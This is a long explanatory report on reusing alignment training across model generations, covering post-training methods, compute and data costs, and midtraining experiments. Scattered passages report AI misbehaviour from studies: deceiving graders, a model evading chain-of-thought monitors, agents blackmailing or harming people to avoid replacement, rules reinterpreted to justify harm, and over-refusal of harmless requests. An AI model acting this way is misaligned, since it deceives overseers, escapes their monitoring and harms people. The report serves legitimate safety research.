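# Reusing Alignment Training Across Model Generations: Costs, Methods and Evidence

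## What has to be repeated when a new model is trained

Developers make a large language model in two phases. They first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In the second phase, called post-training, they train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions, reason through problems and decline some requests. Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make a model follow its developers' and users' intentions and avoid harmful conduct.

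Developers periodically replace their base model, usually with a larger one. A base model and the released models built on it make up a model generation. Much of the post-training a new generation needs repeats what the previous one had. Reusing alignment training means carrying over some of that work from a source model, which has already had the training, to a target model.

### From base model to released model

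For example, suppose a user says they calculated 15% of 80 as 14 and asks the model to confirm. Response A congratulates the user and confirms 14. Response B gives the right answer, 12, and shows the steps: 10% of 80 is 8, and another 5% is 4.

A base model continues text the way its training documents tend to continue, so it might follow a user's homework question with another homework question instead of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models, using a procedure that is still the standard template. Human labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so size alone did not make up for the missing training.

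The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the developer trains the base model to reproduce them. For the percentage question, a contractor would write something like response B, and training would raise the probability of each of its tokens. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

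The next step is to collect preference data. The fine-tuned model generates several responses to one prompt, and people rank them. A record that one response was ranked above another is called a preference label. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time and agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The labels then serve to train a reward model, a model that scores responses as human or AI judges would. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number *r*. For a pair in which B won, training minimises

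−log σ(*r*_B − *r*_A),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If B scores 2 points more than A, σ(2) is about 0.88: the reward model puts the chance that a labeller prefers B at 88%.

In the reinforcement learning stage the language model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. It writes a complete response, a rollout, and the reward model scores it. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely. A reward model is an imperfect judge, though, and a policy that optimises against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well and are bad. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy's output probabilities close to those of a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts *x* and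 rollouts *y*, is

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)],

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response eight times as likely as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β = 1 the response loses 2.1 points of reward. Even with the penalty, InstructGPT got worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates.

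There are two common variations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of B relative to A. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. For the percentage question, this could be a script that looks for 12 and returns 1 or 0, but a script can't determine whether response B was tactful. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on post-training, supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach judgment against a program such as a unit test.

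Developers rarely go through the steps above just once, in order. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams keep updating the preference data, prompts, safety policies and reward models. So developers already repeat a good deal of this work within one generation.

### Alignment training and capability training

Alignment training differs from capability training in its purpose, which is often hard to infer from the training run. For example, a single label that prefers response B to response A can reward both correct arithmetic and telling a user something unwelcome, and nobody could say how much of the resulting weight update was "alignment".

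Frontier developers deliberately mix the two. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes scoring responses for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and using the score as a reward in training. On OpenAI's offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. OpenAI also gave its reasoning model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. On coding tasks of this kind, 17% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 47% for the earlier o3.

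A developer who skips or replaces a training stage meant to improve quality may also change the next generation's honesty without meaning to. OpenAI warns in the same document that reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick a fallible grader, because a successful trick earns a high reward. A milder case comes from Olmo 3, an openly documented model family. Its DPO stage used mostly pairs of answers from other models, and GPT-4.1 judged about half of these pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after this stage and remained elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed.

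Published budgets seldom list alignment separately because developers count by the stages they run on a cluster. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives about 47 days for pretraining and 9 for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning together. *mSFT* (2026) divides the training compute of the older Olmo 2 into the same three stages, and splits reinforcement learning into generating rollouts and learning from them. Even these counts can be incomplete. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, points out that regulatory compute counts often omit synthetic data and reward models. A post-training total is at best an upper bound on the compute that alignment training used in those runs. It excludes labellers' wages and any alignment work done before post-training. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the alignment improvements begin with the composition of the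 pretraining data.

### What alignment work leaves behind

By the time developers release a model, they also have other products of its development, which vary widely in how closely they depend on that model.

| Product | What it is | Dependence on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Documents describing the intended behaviour | None |
| Prompts | Requests and tasks, without responses | Slight: the useful level of difficulty moves |
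| Preference labels | Judgements that one response beats another | Partial: they concern responses that particular models wrote |
| Reward models | Models that score responses | Partial: they can read any response, but learned from certain ones |
| Training recipes | Order of stages, data mixture, learning rates, β | Partial: the order travels better than the settings |
| Changed weights | What post-training did to the base model's numbers | Complete |
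| Tests and monitors | Evaluation sets, graders, systems that watch a model in use | Partial: they run on any model but can stop being informative |

Prompts would have to be filtered again for a stronger target model, using that model's own rollouts. If every rollout on the percentage question gives the answer 12, every rollout gets the same score and the policy has nothing to learn from. The Olmo 3 team therefore discarded prompts that the model already passed too often, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes.

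Preference labels also become less useful over time, for a related reason. The InstructGPT comparisons were between outputs of OpenAI's own models, and the procedure allows for collecting new ones on the current best policy. A judgment that response B is better than response A stays true, but it is of little use once the model no longer writes anything like A. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, shows one way to handle this. Its preference stage used the prompts from HH-RLHF, an older human-labelled dataset, but did not train on the old responses or labels. An existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the new policy's own rollouts, so the stage needed no new human labels. The recipe tracks this stage with a reward-model score on held-out prompts, which doesn't directly measure honesty or safety.

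Reward models can also be used to train policies of other sizes. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, partly to save compute and partly because training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable. Training recipes can involve more trial and error than their published versions show. The Olmo 3 team, for example, ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings.

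Safety tests can become less useful with each new generation of models. OpenAI built a harder test for disallowed content when it assessed GPT-5, because its recent models already scored close to perfect on the standard one. For GPT-6 Astra, it kept known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) as regression tests and retired some older tests of prompt injection, in which hostile instructions sit inside material the model reads. A test's difficulty also depends on which model it was built against. OpenAI (2025) reports in its system card for GPT-4.5 that o3-mini gave safe outputs on 26% of a set of attacks, while GPT-4.5 did so on 51%. Because the attacks were developed against o3-mini, the gap is poor evidence that GPT-4.5 was the safer model.

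Monitoring software reused unchanged on a new model may catch less than it did on the old one. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so they depend on what the model includes there. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

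### Why a new base model forces repetition

The changed weights are the one product that actually behaves well, and they are the hardest to move. Post-training leaves a small adjustment to each of billions of numbers, and an adjustment makes sense only next to the other numbers in the same network. A new base model usually started from different random values and learned from different text. If it is larger, many of its weights have no counterpart in the old model at all. (Between closely related models, adding the old adjustment, the diff vector, can still work.)

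The reinforcement learning objective gives a second reason. For a fixed reward model, the policy that maximises it exactly is

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

Suppose that B scores 2 points more than A and that β = 1. Training then multiplies the odds of B against A by e², about 7.4. If the old reference model gave the two responses equal odds, the trained policy produces B rather than A 88% of the time. If a new reference model tends to flatter more and starts at 20 to 1 in favour of A, training with the same reward model and β results in B only 27% of the time. The result depends on where the model started, so a developer can't assume that reusing last year's settings will reproduce the same behaviour.

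InstructGPT is a small-scale example of this pattern. Reward models of a single size could work for all three policy sizes, but each policy still needed its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Keeping the old base model

The simplest way to reuse alignment training is to keep the same base model and train further from its existing weights, which already include whatever earlier post-training added. Developers can also infer something about a model's behaviour from tests of another model with the same weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it reported an automated alignment assessment of Mythos 5 and expected a similar level of alignment in Fable 5 because the two are the same underlying model.

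OpenAI seems to have relied on this route for well over a year, though the record is partly second-hand. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was its largest model at the time. GPT-5 followed in August, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that its final training run used less compute. Epoch AI thinks this is because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size would have required more experiments, each slower and more expensive, and more post-training data than OpenAI had time to collect. Epoch AI adds that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 to develop once experiments are included.

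Which base model GPT-5 used is less certain. The research firm SemiAnalysis says o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use base models from the GPT-4o era, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, a Chinese news report which also notes that OpenAI never confirmed this. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes GPT-5.5 as the first model after GPT-4.5 for which OpenAI trained a completely new base, which is consistent with this claim. If both are right, OpenAI made all the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 by further post-training an existing base. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a safety approach similar to that of earlier models in the series, with new protections for cybersecurity.

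GPT-4.5, by contrast, was a new and larger base model. OpenAI trained it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback similar to GPT-4o's, along with new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones. OpenAI says that GPT-4.5 "inherits" earlier safety training in refusal behaviour, but it reused data and methods, which it still had to apply to the new weights. On the harder of its two text refusal tests, GPT-4.5 gave safe outputs 85% of the time, against 83% for GPT-4o. But it refused too many harmless requests that combined text and images, complying only 31% of the time, against 48% for GPT-4o.

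Keeping the same base model does not guarantee that a new model will behave as well as the old one, because further training can weaken behaviour that developers did not intend to change. GPT-5's fast model, the successor to GPT-4o, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content failures to be low in severity.

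This route doesn't work when a developer wants a larger base model. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it did. 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the largest training run in OpenAI's history, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs.

A developer in that position has to find out what repeating the old training would cost, which of the products in the table can replace some of that training, and how to tell whether the replacement worked. Rollouts cost more as the model grows, but a written rule does not. Testing the replacement is difficult because a more capable model may answer 12 only because it is better at percentages, which would not be evidence that it will contradict a user when the answer is unwelcome.

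## Estimating what it costs to align a larger model

A developer can estimate the compute for repeating a reinforcement learning stage from the target model's size and the number of tokens in its rollouts. The estimate is rough, but it shows which compute requirements grow with the model. It leaves out supervised fine-tuning, which usually takes much less compute. For the largest InstructGPT model, OpenAI used about a twelfth as much compute on supervised fine-tuning as on reinforcement learning.

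### Operations per rollout token

Let N be the number of parameters in a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter to process every token. Generating one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Learning from that token takes about 6N: 2N to run the model over it again, and 4N to work backwards through the network and calculate how each weight should change. The KL penalty also needs the probability that the reference model gives the same token, which costs another 2N if the reference model is the same size. The total is

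2N + 6N + 2N = 10N operations per rollout token.

The multiplier depends on the training recipe. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight Chinese model, found that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. With no penalty, the reference model is unnecessary and the total falls to 8N. A reward model with R parameters that reads each response once adds 2R per token, which is under 1% of the total for InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and 175-billion-parameter policy. A reward model that writes out an assessment before scoring uses more compute. The formula also omits the compute for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the response. DeepSeek-V3.2 limits this compute by relating each token to 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them.

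Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, similarly divide compute into rollouts, updates and reward-model scoring. They trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. To keep the compute budget roughly fixed, they made the number of training steps inversely proportional to model size, so a schedule of 65 steps for the smallest model becomes 14 for the largest. In their best runs with a 3-billion-parameter policy, updates took about 72% of the compute with rule-based rewards and about 44% with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Their formulas leave the constants as symbols, but using 2 for generation and 6 for updates gives about 72% and 43%, so they probably counted compute much as above, but without the reference model.

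Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. For these models, N in the formula should be the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. A model with 800 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, needs about as many operations per token as a dense model with 40 billion parameters, but it still needs enough memory for all 800 billion. Reinforcement learning is also harder to keep stable than on a dense model. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, so an update may change weights that did not produce the response. DeepSeek's researchers record which experts each token used during generation and force training to use the same ones.

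### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs 400 training steps. Each step uses 128 prompts, the policy writes 8 responses to each prompt, and the average response is 8,000 tokens long, which is typical of a model that reasons at length before answering. The run then produces

400 × 128 × 8 × 8,000 ≈ 3.3 billion rollout tokens.

At 10N operations per token, the same recipe takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 100 times as many, about 2.6 × 10²², for one with 800 billion.

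Pretraining compute grows faster than this if the developer follows a common rule of thumb and uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Pretraining a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, so the total is about 6N × 20N = 120N² operations.

| | 8 billion parameters | 800 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout tokens | 3.3 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Reinforcement learning, operations | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²² |
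| Pretraining tokens | 160 billion | 16 trillion |
| Pretraining, operations | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | 3.4% | 0.034% |

A fixed recipe therefore takes more compute for a larger model, but much less relative to that model's pretraining. If T is the number of rollout tokens and D is the number of pretraining tokens, the ratio of alignment compute to pretraining compute is 10NT / 6ND, or about 1.7 × T/D. N cancels out, so the ratio doesn't depend on model size or on whether N counts total or active parameters. The ratio falls in the example only because the larger model is pretrained on 100 times as much text while the number of rollout tokens stays the same.

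A larger model therefore can't by itself explain a rising ratio of reinforcement learning cost to pretraining cost. If the ratio is rising, developers must be generating more rollout tokens per pretraining token (through longer responses, more steps, more tasks or more attempts at each task), using larger reward models, or paying more for each operation. Reinforcement learning on the 800-billion-parameter model would need about 960 billion rollout tokens, roughly 290 times as many as in the example, to cost 10% as much as pretraining. A developer could reach that total with responses of 32,000 tokens, 4,000 steps and about seven times as many responses per step.

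### From operations to GPU-hours

Counting operations understates the cost of reinforcement learning, because GPUs are inefficient at generating text. A model generates a response one token at a time, and the GPUs must read the weights from memory again for each token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. During an update, the whole response already exists, so the GPUs can process its tokens in parallel. Long rollouts cause further delay because the GPUs are underused while the last few responses in a batch finish.

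Generation accounts for only a fifth of the operations in the 10N estimate, but it can take most of the time. For example, if the chips reach 2% of their peak speed during generation and 30% during everything else, generation takes almost 80% of the GPU-hours, and the run as a whole averages about 8% of peak speed.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that developers reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, which shows how uncertain this figure is. At 10% of peak speed on the H800 chips they use in their estimates, the example run would take about 740 GPU-hours for the small model and 74,000 for the large one. At $2 per GPU-hour, which is within their price range, the runs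 would cost roughly $1,500 and $150,000.

On the same assumptions, pretraining the 800-billion-parameter model at 25% of peak speed would cost about $170 million. Reinforcement learning would then cost 0.085% as much as pretraining, instead of 0.034%. Even at 1% of peak speed, the reinforcement learning run would cost about $1.5 million. A single alignment run is therefore a small expense for anyone who can afford the base model.

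### What developers have reported

The 2022 InstructGPT figures are consistent with this. Ouyang and colleagues report that the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations). Reinforcement learning therefore used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that making models more aligned was cheap relative to pretraining, and that for their customers' tasks it was a better investment than training larger models.

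That 1.6% would be lower for a model pretrained on more tokens per parameter, as is now common. The figure of 3,640 implies that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same reinforcement learning would have used about 0.14% as much compute as pretraining.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a far higher figure, a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It presents this as a deliberate response to open models' poor performance on hard tasks, which it attributes partly to developers spending too little compute after pretraining. If the 10% refers to operations and nearly all of it went to reinforcement learning, the formula implies about 6 rollout tokens for every 100 pretraining tokens. If it refers to money, there would be fewer rollout tokens, since each operation costs more during reinforcement learning.

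The training process DeepSeek describes could account for so many tokens. The developers first trained separate specialist models, each with large-scale reinforcement learning, and used their outputs as training data for the final model. The final model then went through thousands of further training steps. The developers also built more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps.

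Longer responses probably account for much of the increase across the industry. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make productive use of longer outputs. But the number of tokens needed for a given result can also fall. Epoch AI notes that o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Better algorithms can also get more improvement from the same compute. A developer who extrapolates last year's token counts to the next model could therefore estimate too high or too low.

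Estimates of how quickly the share has risen are patchy. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute for reasoning training as GPT-4o used for pretraining. It also estimated that compute for reasoning training was then growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Growth that fast can last only until reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget. It then has to slow to the growth rate of total spending.

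*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, along with a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. Pretraining the 800-billion-parameter model in the example would alone use about three quarters of that amount. If a developer spent a tenth of 10²⁶ operations on reinforcement learning, that would be enough for about 380 repeats of the example run on that model. Anthropic's figure doesn't show how compute was actually split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

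Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports a much higher share. It says that Cursor, which makes a code editor, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post also claims that the same is now true at frontier labs generally, but one coding model built on an existing base is weak evidence for that.

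Research on how developers *should* divide their compute doesn't settle how the share will change. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small training runs and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% of total compute at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) models the whole process mathematically and finds that the best share rises with the budget at first and then falls. Even if the two agreed, extrapolating from 680 million parameters to hundreds of billions would be speculative. The best share for reasoning is also weak evidence of how much training a model needs to behave well.

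### Human data

The compute estimate leaves out the cost of paying people to write prompts, solutions and judgments. That cost depends on the number of items and the expertise each one requires, not on N. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,000 prompts with ranked responses, a dataset that would have cost the same for a policy of any size. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts from customers, without human labels. Labelling was still expensive enough that OpenAI paid only one contractor to judge most comparisons.

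Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data now costs more than the compute for final training runs. They compared the total 2024 revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the published or estimated compute costs of six leading models from that year. The revenue was about 3.1 times higher.

Zhu and Kang also look at two individual models, assuming that a human-made data point costs $100. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning, which would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for compute. In both cases, the data would still cost more than the compute even at $10 per data point.

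This is a good argument about final runs, but it is weaker as a claim about whole budgets. A labelling company's revenue includes work for many customers and purposes beyond the six models compared. The $14 million for MiniMax is what its samples would have cost if people had been paid to produce them, and MiniMax may not have paid people for most of them. The largest problem is that the compute costs leave out experiments. Data looks cheaper than compute once those are included. Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, while Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI alone spent $5 billion on research and development compute that year.

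For reuse, however, the relevant comparison is often with a single run. The worked example uses 51,200 prompts if none repeats. At $100 each, they would cost about $5.1 million, around 35 times the compute bill for the 800-billion-parameter model and more than 3,000 times the bill for the small one. A developer that can reuse the old prompts and answers avoids that cost, whatever it decides about training. It would still have to buy some harder tasks for a stronger model, and people who can write and check those charge more.

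### Experiments and failed runs

AI companies spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. They calculated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, from their Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

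The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could estimate only within a wide range. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than operations, and cover pretraining and post-training together, so they can't show how much experimentation went into alignment.

How much of this cost grows with N depends on the size of the models the developer experiments on. A test on an 8-billion-parameter model costs the same regardless of how large the final model will be. A failed run at 800 billion parameters costs 100 times as much as the same failure at 8 billion. Developers therefore have good reason to make as many decisions as possible using small models, but some problems, such as unstable training, may only appear at full size.

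Reuse could save more here than in the final run. A developer that already knows which data mixture and reward design worked can skip some of the search, even if it trains the new model from scratch. Denain and Wu discuss a similar effect between companies, in which one that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

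### Whether alignment is the expensive part

Post-training has become much more expensive since InstructGPT, but most of the growth that developers have described seems to be in capability training. DeepSeek's specialists all cover capabilities: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. Its high-compute variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, was trained only on reasoning data. Cursor reportedly spent more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining for a coding model, and the rapid growth that Epoch AI described was in reasoning training.

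In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week at one company, and safety work is a different category from alignment training. It could include tests and research that train no released model, and leave out production training that happens to improve honesty. Still, the 6% figure is further evidence that alignment is not the main driver of compute costs.

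Spending on safety compute can grow even if its share of research compute stays small. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers more than research, so 6% of it would not be a meaningful estimate of safety spending. But if research compute grew as fast as the total and the safety share stayed constant, spending on safety compute would also quadruple every year.

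The opposing argument is that the two kinds of training are becoming inseparable. DeepSeek merges reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into one reinforcement learning stage, partly because training in separate stages can make a model forget what it learned earlier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes Anthropic's reinforcement learning as teaching models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless.

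A developer could still ask how much cheaper the run would be without the prompts that train behaviour. Suppose these make up 10% of the prompts and need responses of 1,000 tokens, while the rest need 8,000. Their responses then make up 1.4% of the rollout tokens. But if the developer wants to train honesty in long agentic tasks, where a model might hide a failed test or claim work it hasn't done, the behavioural rollouts have to be as long as the others and the figure rises to 10%. Alignment could become expensive in this way, because bad behaviour in long tasks can only be trained away in long rollouts. The published figures don't show how far this has already happened.

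Training on short conversations takes little compute. With responses of 1,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the example run on the 800-billion-parameter model would cost under $20,000, which is hardly enough to justify a new method. To be worthwhile, reuse has to save human data, experiments or long rollouts, and a method that saves long rollouts would mostly save capability training. The measured savings of a method, and the number of target models needed to recover its cost, therefore depend heavily on which of these expenses the comparison includes.

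## Reusing written rules, data, reward models and training recipes

A developer can reuse rules, prompts, labels, reward models and recipes without transferring any weights. This can reduce the human labour and experiments needed, but the developer still has to train the new model.

### Turning written rules into training data

Written rules are easier to reuse than data, reward models or training recipes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers all of the company's mainline, general-access models in one document. Reusing such a document saves developers from deciding again how a model should handle conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, but they still have to update it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says that OpenAI revises its equivalent, the Model Spec, as it collects feedback and finds cases the document doesn't cover.

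Developers have to turn written rules into training data before a model will follow them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with its constitution. Anthropic split the document into sections, and for each one a Claude model wrote a request from an invented user who wanted advice on an ethical problem, such as how to settle a copyright dispute. The model improved the wording of the request, then drafted a response under extra instructions to act in line with the constitution. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit that section better.

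Anthropic tested the result on fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on 3 million tokens of advice conversations reduced that to about 1%, the same as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. Without the final rewrite, in which a capable model checks each response against the rules, the rate was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on that step. The procedure doesn't need people to write or label responses, so a developer can rerun it when the rules change or a better model is available to do the writing.

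Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They generate varied documents that discuss the rules and the reasons for them, and train the base model to predict this text, as in pretraining. They then fine-tune the model on example conversations. The idea is that examples alone are ambiguous, and a model already trained on the reasons is more likely to learn the intended lesson from them.

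In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one as a liking for affordable things and the other as a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned identically on conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the affordability model preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American political positions.

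A more serious test used scenarios in which an email agent discovers that its company may replace it and can do harm to prevent this. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written-out reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Because the models come from successive generations, the experiment is also a small test of reusing one specification. Fine-tuning alone worked much better on the newer model, while adding midtraining gave similar results on both.

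Midtraining can also reduce the number of example conversations a developer needs. Li and colleagues midtrained on 41 million tokens of documents and then needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to match the results of fine-tuning alone. At 6N operations per token, training the 800-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on that many tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of its reinforcement learning run, though a model that large might need more documents. The advantage shrank as fine-tuning data increased. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning eventually caught up, but by then both methods scored so close to zero that the test could barely distinguish them.

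When Li and colleagues used five rules without explanations, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons for each rule cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed subrules cut it only to 12%. A developer who carries over a list of rules should probably carry over the explanations too.

### Whether the effect survives later training

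Other experiments with midtraining have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents in which fictional AIs behave well. The effect mostly disappeared after reasoning training, and on agentic tests the model was no better than one trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. But the documents were stories and reports about AIs in particular situations, not explanations of a specification, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but their environments rewarded harmless behaviour, so training on mathematics and code may be a harder test.

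Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked at what happens when later training data contradicts documents a model was trained on earlier. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained models on documents about AIs that use a charter of fairness rules to make these assignments. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. On new cases where the charter and profit favoured different choices, a model with 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%. The model could still describe and endorse the charter, so asking about its values would not have revealed the problem.

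Rules that appeared only in the documents also transferred poorly. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses and tested the other two. Midtraining raised the large model's compliance with those two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. They ran most conditions only once, the task is artificial, and frontier developers may have better methods. Even so, a developer who reuses documents about its rules should check whether anything else in the new model's training rewards the opposite behaviour, because a small amount of such training may be enough to undo the documents' effect.

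### Preference data from an older model

Reusing preference labels saves the cost of new human judgments, but old labels lose value once the new model no longer writes responses like the rejected ones. The quantity that DPO minimises shows why. For the percentage question, where response A confirms the user's wrong answer of 14 and response B corrects it, this is

−log σ(β log [π(B)/π_ref(B)] − β log [π(A)/π_ref(A)]).

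This depends only on how far training has moved B relative to A. If the new model almost never writes A, training can still reduce the loss by making A even rarer, which no user would notice. The new model may have a subtler fault, such as giving the right answer but assuring the user that 14 was a sensible way to round it. The old pairs can't directly penalise a response that the old model never wrote. And if B is clumsier than what the new model writes by default, making B more likely makes the new model worse.

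Part of this problem can appear even with new pairs. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to use DPO in which the model mainly learned to make rejected responses extremely unlikely, rather than to make preferred ones more likely.

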